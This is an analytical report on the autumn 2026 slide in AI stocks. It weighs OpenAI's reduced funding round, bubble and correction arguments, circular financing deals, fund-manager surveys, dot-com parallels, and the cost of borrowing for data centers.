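OpenAI gave its fullest public account on 16 November, when Sarah Friar, its finance chief, and Sam Altman spoke at an event held by the news site Semafor. Friar said that OpenAI was closing a smaller round at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that she called the round opportunistic and unplanned, and said investors got in touch after a prominent news outlet ran a mistaken story about OpenAI seeking money.

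Her remarks put the $1.25 trillion valuation on the record. Most of the other details still depend on unnamed sources. Bloomberg and Reuters each had a source for the $11 billion, and both the Financial Times and CNBC reported the $20 billion target, but the $15 billion comes only from CNBC.

Friar's version and the press reports agree that investors approached OpenAI, but they differ on what happened first. The Financial Times reported on 15 September, in the first story about the talks, that OpenAI had already held early conversations with investors. If Friar meant that story, either it was wrong or the talks it supposedly prompted had already begun.

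She has some support for calling the round "opportunistic". CNBC's sources were already using the word on 22 October, when the target was still up to $30 billion, so OpenAI did not invent it to excuse the later cut. But an opportunistic round can still fall short of its target, and the extra time for investors and the reported arm-twisting suggest that by late November OpenAI wanted the money more than the word implies.

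Altman said at the same event that journalists were more skeptical about AI than investors, whom he described as bullish. By then, investors had put in at most half of the $30 billion OpenAI first sought. Altman also repeated that the company would go public eventually, but warned of "real downsides" to a listing during a volatile period for the industry. The Financial Times has since reported that OpenAI is aiming to list in the first half of 2027.

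OpenAI otherwise said little about the round. It declined to comment to the Financial Times in September and to Bloomberg on 6 November, and did not immediately respond to Reuters after it cut the target. It answered the December report by pointing to its growth in users and revenue. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that some backers were irritated that the lower valuation had been presented to them as a benefit. A lower price benefits new buyers, but most of the named backers were existing shareholders, who also had to accept a lower value for the shares they already owned than OpenAI had led them to expect.

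## The case that an AI bubble had begun to deflate

Some investors and commentators saw the Nasdaq's fall and OpenAI's trouble raising money as the start of the same collapse. They argued that AI share prices assumed enormous future profits, while building data centers cost more than AI brought in, so outside investors had to cover the difference. Once those investors hesitated, AI companies would have to spend less, and the chipmakers and cloud companies whose shares had risen most would lose sales. On this view, OpenAI's smaller round was the first visible sign of that hesitation.

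### Who held the view

The British economics writer Grace Blakeley (2026), in *OpenAI's doom loop*, argued on 2 December that the AI boom was "starting to run out of steam" and that OpenAI's difficulties could hurt the companies tied to it. In *Abschied vom KI-Rausch*, written for the German fund manager Shareholder Value, Heiko Böhmer (2026) saw the first signs of weakness in the boom and pointed to a rapid fall in Nvidia's shares in November. Wilkins (2026), in *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow*, quoted a report by the group OpenMarkets that called the AI bubble "unique in recent history in its size, scope, and risk". The article appeared on 26 October, four days before news of OpenAI's lower target.

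The European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England were more careful. Both warned of what could happen, but neither said that a collapse had started. The ECB warned in November that "a shift in the AI narrative could trigger an abrupt market repricing", as quoted in Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said on 9 November that AI investment was helping Britain's economy but endangered financial stability if markets had overvalued the returns or if profits arrived late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn, rather than a steady loss of faith.

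Official warnings are also a poor guide to when shares will fall. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said US shares were at risk of a "sudden, sharp correction" (Stewart and Makortoff, 2025, *US stock markets are at risk of sharp falls, warns IMF*). The Nasdaq was then at about 22,500 points, and a year later, after three losing weeks, it was still about 13% higher.

### Prices that depend on future profits

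Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, writes in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that AI share prices "depend on very ambitious earnings expectations". The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB thought competition from cheaper AI models and worries about financing could upset those expectations.

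In early October, leaked documents showed that OpenAI had cut its 2026 revenue forecast by $20 billion, according to *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink* (Wilkins, 2026). The cut equals about ten months of revenue at the rate OpenAI reported in March. Wilkins concluded that demand for AI was much lower than expected, but one company's forecast isn't enough to establish that, because OpenAI's customers may have gone to Anthropic or Google instead.

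Critics of the bubble view reply that a high price is reasonable if the profits arrive, and so far many have. JRJ's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026) reports that the IMF, in its October stability report, noted that the companies at the core of the AI industry had been profitable, which eased the pressure on their valuations. This is a good answer to the claim that AI shares have no earnings behind them, but a weaker one to the argument about spending, because Nvidia's profits come from the data centers that other companies are building and will fall if those companies build less.

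### The gap between spending and cash

Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion in the year to September. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the hyperscalers' share of global investment-grade bond issuance has risen from less than 1% in 2024 to 10%. OpenAI depends on outside investors even more than the hyperscalers do.

The hyperscalers, however, are choosing to spend this money and could stop. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, and cutting that by roughly a fifth would raise its free cash flow to about zero. Its cloud sales were also growing by 39% a year.

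But people who believe there is a bubble predict exactly such a cut. It would protect Amazon and take tens of billions of dollars in orders away from chipmakers and builders. Both sides agree that the hyperscalers can survive a slowdown, but they disagree about whether the suppliers' share prices would hold up.

By the end of October, Amazon had reported its results and kept its spending plan, so the last step of the bubble argument, in which spending falls and suppliers lose sales, was still a forecast. Investors were becoming less patient, however. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, told clients that the AI trade was moving from "hopes and dreams" into a "'show me' phase", the Associated Press reported.

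### Whether OpenAI's round was a sign of hesitation

The timing of OpenAI's cut made it look like part of a wider retreat. Late on the same day, 30 October, the rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook on Meta from stable to negative. Jason Ma reported the two events together in the Fortune article *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (2026).

Blakeley gives two reasons for OpenAI's difficulty. Investors had become warier of AI, and there was little money left to invest, because the largest technology companies already made up a third of the value of the S&P 500 and had borrowed heavily. She wrongly says that OpenAI tried to go public in September at about $1.5 trillion and turned to private investors when that failed. The round was private from the start.

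Her article also contains the best evidence against her first reason. Anthropic raised $100 billion in its November IPO, five times OpenAI's reduced target. Investors who had lost faith in AI would hardly have put so much into OpenAI's closest rival. Investors may have preferred Anthropic, or they may have been saving their money for its IPO during OpenAI's funding round.

This objection does not refute Blakeley's second reason, and the IPO even supports it. If Anthropic took money that OpenAI would otherwise have received, the supply of investment money was limited. But investors can run short of money without losing belief in AI's future profits, and the shortage could ease when they have new savings to invest.

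The ECB warned that a wave of large listings could be a sign of "late-cycle exuberance", according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). Owners like to sell when prices are high, so the IPO could also be a sign of a bubble. But if OpenAI's failure to raise $30 billion and Anthropic's success in raising $100 billion both count as signs of a bubble, fundraising results are a weak test of whether there is one.

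### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then buys from the supplier. Chipmakers and cloud companies have made many such deals with AI developers. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, by two IMF officials (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), describes a review of 14 of these deals since 2023. The AI companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and in return promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue. The equity covers $300 billion of that promise and doesn't have to be repaid. Because the debt does, customers and new investors will eventually have to supply the other $1.1 trillion or so, before interest.

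Amazon's deal with OpenAI shows how the loop works. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. In February 2026 the two companies expanded that agreement by $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, an investment that became part of the March round. Amazon gained a very large customer and a stake that would rise in value if OpenAI did well, while OpenAI gained cash and a supply of computing. As a result, good news for either company made the other look more valuable.

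The same deal can also hurt both companies. Suppose OpenAI never meets either of the conditions attached to $35 billion of Amazon's money. It then has that much less to spend and buys less computing from Amazon. Amazon lowers its forecast for cloud sales, and its shares fall. Amazon's stake in OpenAI loses value at the same time and for the same reason.

The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" because the investments lose value "precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired", according to its report as quoted by Stan. If the supplier has also lent money, the loan becomes riskier too. Jason Wu, one of the two officials, called the result a "triple whammy".

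Amazon could probably bear the damage. If OpenAI spread its $138 billion of purchases evenly, it would spend about $18 billion a year, or a tenth of Amazon's current cloud sales. Smaller companies that rent out AI computing are more exposed because they have more debt and lower profits. Stan also reports that a handful of AI companies hold most of the financing and most of the revenue promises, so trouble at one of them would affect several suppliers at once.

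Defenders of these deals can point out that the computers are real and that other customers could rent them. Amazon's $50 billion also covers only about 36% of what OpenAI has promised to buy from Amazon, so the deal makes sense for Amazon only if OpenAI finds paying customers. Circular financing does make demand harder to measure, as the ECB complained, because a cloud company's sales figures don't show how much of the money originally came from suppliers, but such financing doesn't prove that demand is fake.

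Official concern grew during 2026. In April the IMF said a slowdown in AI investment could hurt companies that relied on circular financing, but the effect on financial stability looked "modest currently". By October it ranked a fall in AI-related assets among the three most likely triggers of market turmoil. In November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", though it found that the autumn's market swings had done little damage elsewhere.

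### What fund managers said

Bank of America surveys professional investors monthly about their holdings and fears. For its October survey, it questioned 161 managers between 2 and 8 October, around the day the Nasdaq set its record, according to JRJ's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026). It published the next survey on 17 November. The "net overweight" in the table is the share of managers who hold more in technology stocks than their benchmark index does, minus the share who hold less.

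| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Net overweight in technology | 37% | 12% |
| Managers naming an AI bubble as the top risk | 23% | 34% |
| Managers naming a disorderly rise in bond yields | 31–33% | 13% |
| Cash as a share of assets | 3.9% | 3.6% |

Fund managers cut their overweight in technology stocks by the most since June 2006, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). In November, 52% of managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more. Bank of America's strategists said the answers showed the end of "AI euphoria". These findings are the strongest evidence that professional investors were turning against the boom.

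The November survey is weaker evidence about October. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that rising bond yields were the managers' top worry in September and October, and that an AI bubble overtook them only in November. By then the managers had seen the October losses and the US midterm elections, which Kommersant says changed their expectations considerably. Their fear of a bubble may have been as much a result of falling prices as a cause.

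EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) reports that the 34% had chosen an AI bubble as the top "tail risk", meaning an unlikely event that would do great harm. A manager could choose it without believing that a bubble existed. The October survey included a more direct question, and 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 while 42% did not. Taken literally, the 45%'s answer means that the bubble was still to come and that prices would rise further.

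Al Bayan's *أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا منذ 20 عاماً* (2026) says that 38% of managers thought companies were spending too much on AI, while HedgeCo.Net gives 38% as the share who expected the next credit crisis to start with hyperscalers' bonds. Both may be right, or one outlet may have attached the number to the wrong question.

Managers had not fled, either. They still held more technology than their benchmarks, kept very little cash, and only 3% predicted a recession.

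### The comparison with the dot-com fall

The best-known precedent is the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, when investors bid up shares in internet companies. The IMF compared the AI boom to it in 2025. Investor Daily's *IMF flags tech boom, repricing threats rising* reported that in both booms, optimism about a new technology raised share prices, drove a surge of investment and encouraged people whose wealth had grown to spend more. The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) reported that the US market had also become more concentrated in a few companies than it was in the dot-com years.

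The Nasdaq fell unevenly between March 2000 and October 2002, losing 78% of its value, and did not close above its old peak until April 2015.

| Date | Nasdaq close | Below the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2000 | 5,049 | – |
| 23 May 2000 | 3,165 | 37% |
| 17 July 2000 | 4,275 | 15% |
| 29 December 2000 | 2,471 | 51% |
| 21 September 2001 | 1,423 | 72% |
| 4 January 2002 | 2,059 | 59% |
| 9 October 2002 | 1,114 | 78% |

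The Nasdaq's 2026 decline was at first much gentler than its 2000 decline. Eighteen trading days after the 2000 peak, the index was down about 17%, compared with 7.8% on 30 October 2026. But the index rebounded 35% between May and July 2000, so a recovery of a few weeks would not have disproved the bubble view.

Strong sales at suppliers are even less reassuring. Cisco, which made much of the internet's equipment, was still reporting sales growth in the quarter that ended in January 2001, ten months after the Nasdaq's peak. Its sales fell by 30% the next quarter. If AI followed the same course, chipmakers could report excellent results well into a collapse.

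The dot-com years also had circular financing. In 1998 Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecom company that bought Lucent's products. When Lucent refused to lend more in 2001, Winstar went bankrupt, owing Lucent about $700 million. Lucent lost a customer and most of its loan at the same time, and the IMF fears something similar could happen with AI.

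The comparison fails most clearly on profits. Many dot-com companies had hardly any revenue, while the companies that dominate the Nasdaq in 2026 are among the most profitable in the world. The hyperscalers can also absorb a failed investment that would have ruined a company like Winstar. OpenAI looks more like the companies that failed in 2001 because it has large losses and constantly needs new money, though its revenue is far larger than theirs was.

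The years before the 2000 peak show how hard it is to tell when a bubble is ending. The Nasdaq fell by almost 30% between July and October 1998, nearly four times as much as in October 2026, and then more than tripled in 17 months. An investor who had correctly spotted the bubble but took that fall for its end would have missed most of the rise.

Statistical tests for bubbles have the same trouble with timing. Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu developed one in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (2011), using monthly prices and dividends from 1973 to 2005. The test looks for explosive growth, in which a price climbs at an accelerating rate that dividends don't match. They repeat it as each month of data is added, and the first month with a clear result marks the start of the bubble. For the Nasdaq, that month was in mid-1995, almost five years before the peak, when the index was at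 less than a fifth of its peak level. Such an early signal gives little indication of when prices will fall, and the test can't distinguish a bubble from a rise that larger future profits would justify.

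## The case that this was a correction in a sound boom

Many strategists thought AI shares had risen too fast and were due for a fall, but that the boom was healthy. They expected companies to keep building data centers, profits to keep growing and share prices to recover. They usually called the fall a correction, although by 30 October the Composite had not lost the 10% that usually defines one.

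Many still held this view after much larger losses. Reuters' *Nasdaq plunges 5% a day after Anthropic debut* (2026) collected comments on 20 November, at the end of a week in which the index fell 10%, and reported that investors largely still believed in AI. Lawrence Gillum, a strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, said the decline was "not a bubble bursting".

### Tigay's "show me" phase and Turnquist's charts

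Joe Tigay's remark that the AI trade was entering a "show me" phase only partly supports this view. Investors who ask for proof have not given up on AI, and in late October they treated companies differently according to their results. Alphabet, which had negative free cash flow, crashed, while Microsoft, whose free cash flow was still positive, barely moved. But Tigay did not predict that AI companies would supply the proof, and a bubble would also end with investors asking for proof that companies couldn't supply.

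Adam Turnquist, Gillum's colleague at LPL, told Kiplinger that if the largest technology companies weakened further against the rest of the market, it would suggest that leadership "is rotating away from mega-cap stocks". Such a shift would support the view that the decline was a correction, because a market is sturdier when it relies less on a few very large companies.

Turnquist's reasons for their weakness give this case less support. He blamed heavy AI spending, rising financing costs and slower growth in some hyperscalers' main businesses. Those businesses help pay for the data centers, and Alphabet's advertising revenue had grown at its slowest rate in five quarters and Amazon's online sales at their slowest in three years. Turnquist also said Apple had beaten its peers in October because it owned fewer costly assets and still generated plenty of cash. Investors were rewarding a company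 that had mostly stayed out of the race to build data centers, which does little to show that the boom was sound.

### How a slowdown could prolong the boom

Ed Yardeni, a veteran market strategist, said on 26 October that obstacles to AI investment were "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reports that he named three: investors' doubts about paying for it all, shortages of electricity and grid capacity, and a political backlash against data centers.

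Companies build data centers they may never fill when money is easy to get. As it gets scarcer, lenders turn away the weakest projects, which leaves less unused capacity to cause a crash later. This was already happening to the "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing, whose borrowing costs had soared. Yardeni expected the hyperscalers to keep their access to finance because their balance sheets were strong.

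The week's other deals partly supported his view. While OpenAI was cutting its target, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares. Anthropic's listing documents showed its cash flow had turned positive in the first half of the year. OpenAI's shortfall could therefore mean that investors had become choosier about AI companies without turning against AI.

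The consultancy Oxford Economics said that a slowdown would also reduce demand for chips, which would ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners told Reuters that hyperscalers would have more free cash flow if they spent less, and that they already owned many of the data centers they needed.

Yardeni's argument works only if the obstacles prevent overbuilding without cutting spending so far that chipmakers miss the sales their share prices assume. Ma cites projections that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If they do, scarce money will have done little to prevent overbuilding. Yardeni himself warned that shares could fall further if the obstacles grew, because AI had become a major source of profits and economic growth.

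A long boom also doesn't guarantee that share prices will recover. Saperstein expected AI use to keep accelerating, but he described the fall as a "repricing" for slower growth in technology profits. If he was right, AI use could keep growing while investors who bought on 6 October waited years to break even.

### Strong profits and cheaper shares

According to The Straits Times, third-quarter profits in the S&P 500 were on course by 23 October to rise more than 32%, a little above earlier forecasts. The index had fallen at the same time, so investors were paying less for each dollar of profit.

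Jim Cramer, a CNBC host, made the same point about Nvidia in early November. He said its shares traded at less than 12 times the next year's earnings and predicted that this would "prove to be a bargain". He also rejected the comparison with 2000, when investors bid up "hundreds of worthless companies", according to Thoelcke (2026), in *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished*.

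Company leaders, including AMD's Lisa Su and Intel's managers, reported no shortage of customers. Both companies sell chips, so they benefit if investors believe this. Amazon's decision to keep its spending plan is better evidence of demand, because the company will lose a lot of money if it is wrong.

However, third-quarter profits are weak evidence against the worry that brought shares down, because they cover July to September and investors were worried about whether AI spending would pay off in later years. AI spending also produced part of those profits. Cramer's figure depends on a forecast, and Nvidia's shares would prove less cheap than they looked if its customers cut their orders. Jim Awad of Clearstead Advisors, who expected shares to recover, told Reuters on 20 November that analysts had not yet cut their profit estimates for the next year by much, but naturally would if the turbulence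 continued.

### Money moving into other shares

Investors were still buying shares in sectors outside technology, such as energy and health care. Ryan Detrick, chief market strategist at the investment firm Carson Group, told MarketWatch on 2 November that most of the S&P 500's 11 sectors had risen that day while technology pulled the index down, much as in the previous month.

Liz Ann Sonders, a strategist at the brokerage Charles Schwab, measured the same change differently. In early November about 75% of S&P 500 companies had beaten the index over the past month, up from 17% a few weeks before. Her numbers suggest that the market's dependence on a few companies, which had worried UBS, was easing. But they don't show that 75% of shares rose, because a company can beat a falling index by falling less.

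Some of the money that left technology shares stayed in the stock market, but some went into government bonds. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from more than 5.30% early in October to 4.92% on the 30th, according to the Associated Press. The S&P 500 also fell, so gains in other sectors did not make up for the losses in technology. Investors also had a separate reason to buy energy shares, which reached a record on 23 October after attacks in Saudi Arabia had raised fears about oil supplies.

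The shift between sectors is good evidence against a general panic. It doesn't show whether the decline was a correction or a deflating bubble, because many older companies' shares also rose in 2000 while the Nasdaq collapsed.

### How often the Nasdaq falls this far

Keith Lerner, chief market strategist at the bank Truist, pointed out in mid-October that sharp falls had been common throughout the boom. 吳 (2026) reports in *AI 科技股震盪引擔憂* that the S&P 500's technology sector had lost more than 6% in five days on 12 occasions since October 2022. Five of those falls were between 10% and 26%. A fund that tracks the sector still gained 238% over the period, compared with 114% for the S&P 500.

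Lerner's count is biased because it leaves out crashes. It starts when share prices began to climb and covers only a period in which they kept climbing, so recoveries were bound to follow the earlier falls.

In *Tech Stocks Just Sent a Signal They Have Sent 27 Times*, Phillips (2026) counted each time since 1999 that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 first closed 10% below its high of the past year. The 28th was on 2 November 2026. The table shows how the fund did after the other 27, leaving out cases too recent to measure.

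| Time after the first 10% fall | Cases in which the fund was higher | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21 of 27 | 78% |
| 6 months | 22 of 26 | 85% |
| 12 months | 19 of 25 | 76% |

The median gain after a year was 18%. All six losses followed signals in 2000, 2008 and 2022. The fund took 23 months to recover after the 2022 fall, 38 months after 2008 and 16 years after 2000.

These odds are close to normal. The Nasdaq-100 rose in 20 of the 26 calendar years from 2000 to 2025, or 77%, compared with 76% in the table. A 10% fall was therefore not a particular sign of either a crash or a bargain. The Composite's 7.8% fall was an even weaker signal, since every 10% fall passes through 7.8% first.

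The closest match to the October 2026 decline came a year earlier, when the Composite also fell 7.8%, over 16 trading days between 29 October and 20 November 2025. That decline didn't turn into a crash, but the recovery was slow. The Nasdaq-100 still hadn't passed its October 2025 high when it fell into a correction in the spring of 2026.

The correction view held up under a harder test in June 2026. On 5 June the Nasdaq fell 4.2%, its largest one-day loss in points up to then. Mike Wilson, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, called the sell-off a "healthy reset", according to 卜 in *大摩Wilson：半导体大跌不意味着牛市终结*. He said that too many investors had crowded into chip shares, which had gained 96% for the year, and that company profits were still strong. The Nasdaq went on to set its October record. But Wilson had also warned that shares could suffer if the ten-year Treasury yield rose clearly above 4.5%.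 In October the yield was above 4.9% even after falling, so his June reasoning gives weaker support for the correction view of the October decline.

### Intel, Binance and the midterm elections

The case for a correction would be stronger if much of the fall came from bad news that had little to do with whether AI was worth the money. Intel's forecast and the theft from Binance were news of this kind, but they came too late to affect any trading before the last day of the month. By then the Nasdaq had already lost 1,415 of the 2,163 points it lost between its record and the end of October. Even if these two events caused all of the last day's fall, they would explain only about a third of the total.

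Intel's fall directly accounted for only about a quarter of a percentage point of the Nasdaq's 2.9% drop on 30 October. Intel has roughly 5 billion shares, and each lost about $26 that day, wiping about $130 billion from an index worth about $50 trillion. Intel's news probably did more damage by frightening investors in other chipmakers.

Intel's weak forecast may even have been a side effect of strong demand for AI. Ehsan reports that Intel's managers linked the slowdown in personal computers to memory prices. Data centers had helped push up chip prices, and when memory is expensive, computers cost more and fewer people buy them. Investors who sold Nvidia because of Intel's forecast may have misread it.

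The Binance theft explains almost none of the Nasdaq's decline. Bitcoin fell from more than $86,000 earlier in October to below $77,000. But even if Coinbase and Strategy had been worth $200 billion together, a 10% fall in both would have taken only 0.04% off the Nasdaq.

The effect of nerves about the 3 November midterm elections is harder to measure, because they could have influenced prices all month. The Straits Times called the vote a growing concern on 23 October, and a week later the Associated Press described the market as increasingly shaky before the vote. But investors had known the date for years, so only changes in the expected result could have moved prices. Reporters mainly gave other reasons for the month's five largest falls.

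The sell-off after the vote also suggests that the elections played a small part in October's decline. Chip and AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, after the Democrats won. Investors would have had less reason to sell then if they had already priced in that result. Yardeni had said before the vote that the elections were unlikely to derail the economy, whichever party won.

The elections also mattered to AI's value. Eric Weiner, an editor at Bloomberg, argued that newly Democratic-led states would feel free to refuse data centers because the companies behind them had donated to Republicans. An AI company that can't build where it wants will probably earn less, so investors who sold for this reason were making a judgment about AI.

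### Why the start of a crash looks the same

The main objection is that every crash starts with a fall that looks like a correction. In 2000, 2008 and 2022, an investor who had seen only the first 10% fall could not tell from its size that more was coming. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, agreed that 10% falls were fairly regular but told MarketWatch that this one might be harder to recover from. Many investors already held a lot of technology shares and had little spare cash to buy more.

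Supporters reply that their main argument was always about profits and spending, not size. They think a crash requires one of these to collapse, and neither had by the end of October. The economist Skanda Amarnath, who still called the period an AI boom, doubted that there would be much warning before a collapse. He said in early November that AI investment tends to be "on or off", and that spending on the technology and equipment most sensitive to it was close to 8% of the US economy. If it stopped, housing or any other sector would struggle to fill the gap quickly.

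The correction view is also hard to prove wrong while prices are falling, because a strategist can treat a small fall as a chance to buy and a large one as a useful clear-out. Dan Ives, one of the best-known AI optimists, called the rout of 5 November a "golden buying opportunity", according to Insider Monkey's *Dan Ives’ Top 10 AI Revolution Stock Picks*. A fund that invests in AI companies carries his name, so he has a reason to encourage buyers. Mark Hackett of Nationwide Financial suggested on 20 November that a final wave of selling could help shares recover. Investors who bought on 30 October had lost about 5% by 27 November, when the Composite closed at 24,129.50, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

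Spending on data centers could show whether the boom is sound, but perhaps not soon. Timna Tanners, who covers metals and mining companies for the bank Wells Fargo, called current spending "pretty sticky" and said the real test would come in 2028. If she is right, suppliers could report good profits throughout 2027 even if the boom is unsound.

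## The case that the price of borrowed money was the cause

Some investors and executives thought demand for AI was sound and blamed the decline on the cost of financing data centers. They argued that customers wanted more computing than anyone could supply, but that money for construction had become scarce and expensive, so companies would build less than their share prices reflected.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that demand from neoclouds was "off the charts" but capital was hard to find. Hock Tan, who runs the chip designer Broadcom, warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, reports that Yardeni collected these remarks in late October and asked whether enough capital existed to pay for everyone's plans. Two weeks earlier, Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*,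 had described growing "fear and exasperation" among lenders.

Huang and Tan sell chips, so they have a motive to say that their customers lack money rather than a desire for more chips. Lenders have no such motive, and several were pulling back. The head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was close to the most it could lend to the industry. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit.

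Kristina Hooper, chief market strategist at the investment firm Man Group, saw "certainly the potential" for less investment in data centers in 2027 than forecasters had projected, The Straits Times reported on 23 October. She linked this to investors' doubts about AI shares, not specifically to the cost of borrowing, so her remark fits the bubble view just as well. The technology writer Michael Parekh was more hopeful in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026), forecasting that companies would finish the data centers, but more slowly.

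### How interest rates affect AI shares

Higher interest rates lower the value today of profits that a company will earn in the future. The formula is:

value today = future profit ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Here n is the number of years until the profit arrives, and r is the yearly return investors demand, which is roughly the yield on government bonds plus an extra amount for risk.

Suppose a company will earn $100 in ten years. If investors demand 9% a year, that profit is worth $42.24 today. If they demand 10%, it is worth $38.55, or 8.7% less. A profit of $100 due in one year would lose only 0.9% of its value, from $91.74 to $90.91. Rising rates therefore lower share prices most when buyers are counting on distant profits, as many buyers of AI shares are.

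Higher rates also make some data centers unprofitable. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, compare two companies that rent out the same Nvidia chips to the same customers, one borrowing at 7% and the other at 15%. They put the difference in borrowing costs at $80 million a year on "$1 billion in annual loan repayments", but that figure is correct only if $1 billion is the amount borrowed.

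A hypothetical data center costs $1 billion, all of it borrowed and repaid in five equal yearly payments. It earns $270 million a year after running costs, and its chips are worthless after five years.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Left over each year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $243.9 million | $26.1 million |
| 10% | $263.8 million | $6.2 million |
| 15% | $298.3 million | −$28.3 million |

The project breaks even at an interest rate of about 10.9%. Above that, it loses money even if every chip has a paying customer. A change of a few tenths of a point in government yields matters much less. Raising the project's rate from 7% to 7.37% would add only $2.4 million to the yearly payment. The credit spread usually determines whether a project is worth building.

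### From the war to the Federal Reserve's October decision

The war with Iran raised energy prices, which raised inflation. On 29 April, the Federal Reserve said that inflation was elevated partly because of global energy prices. It kept its interest rate at 3.5% to 3.75% that day and again in July, when three of the 12 voters dissented, then raised it in September.

When a report on the morning of 14 October showed that inflation had risen again, the ten-year Treasury yield briefly passed 5.30%. Lenders want a higher yield when they expect inflation to reduce the value of what they get back, or the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate.

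On 28 October the Federal Reserve voted 10–2 to keep its rate at 3.75% to 4%. Both dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted a quarter-point increase (Gioino 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). Cook's vote was a surprise. The committee described economic growth as "strong", up from "solid" in September. Traders were betting on a rate increase in December.

Pringle (2026) traces the Federal Reserve's inflation problem to the Middle East in *The Fed's decision to hold interest rates steady*. Raising rates cannot produce more oil, which is an argument for waiting. But waiting gave AI companies little relief, because most of them borrow for years at a time and long-term yields depend on where investors expect rates to go. Two days after the decision, the two-year Treasury yield was 4.592%, more than half a point above the top of the Federal Reserve's target range, so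 investors evidently thought more increases were likely.

### How much AI companies borrowed

Bloomberg's *AI’s $3 Trillion Build-Out Spurs Debt Boom and Creates New Risk* (2026) reported in February that the AI build-out would cost more than $3 trillion, too much for even the largest technology companies to pay from their own cash. Bankers expected the build-out to need every kind of debt, including safe corporate bonds, junk bonds and private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks.

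On 16 October, Mills (2026) warned in the Axios article *Banks are pulling back* that a third of AI capital expenditure was now coming from debt. Wall Street sources had earlier told Axios that there was nothing to worry about as long as companies paid in cash. The figure came from a Goldman Sachs prediction that large technology companies would borrow more than a third of the money for their AI investments in 2027, so Mills was wrong to present it as the current share.

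Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures that Mills cites. Lenders' reluctance explains this 80% fall better than a drop in borrowers' need for money, because the interest rates borrowers paid rose. If borrowers had simply needed less, rates should have fallen as lenders competed for the remaining business.

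But two months of data are weak evidence of a trend, and companies could still borrow. In the last week of October, SpaceX and Microsoft alone raised $65 billion in debt, nearly three times what the whole industry raised in September.

Interest rates rose even for safe projects. Blakeley (2026) reports in *The AI boom is running out of credit* that the highest-rated data center bonds yielded less than 5% in January, and that similar bonds yielded nearly 7% by 19 November. Bank analysts warned that such bonds would become much harder to sell as yields approached 8%. A 7% yield would represent a credit spread of about two percentage points over the end-of-October Treasury yield.

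Companies with low credit ratings paid more to borrow. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) put their average yield at 8.41% on 14 October, the highest in 18 months. That was only about three percentage points above the ten-year Treasury yield, so much of the increase came from government bonds. Lenders were worried mainly about a few heavy borrowers in AI, rather than risky companies in general.

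### CoreWeave and Oracle

CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, became the main example. It issued bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). On 14 October, the second day of heavy selling, the bonds' yield passed 15% and the company's shares fell 15.5%. The yield was then about ten percentage points above Treasuries, the level at which traders usually call a bond distressed.

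Another CoreWeave bond, due in 2031, briefly yielded more than 16% that week, and CoreWeave's shares fell by more than a quarter in five trading days, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026).

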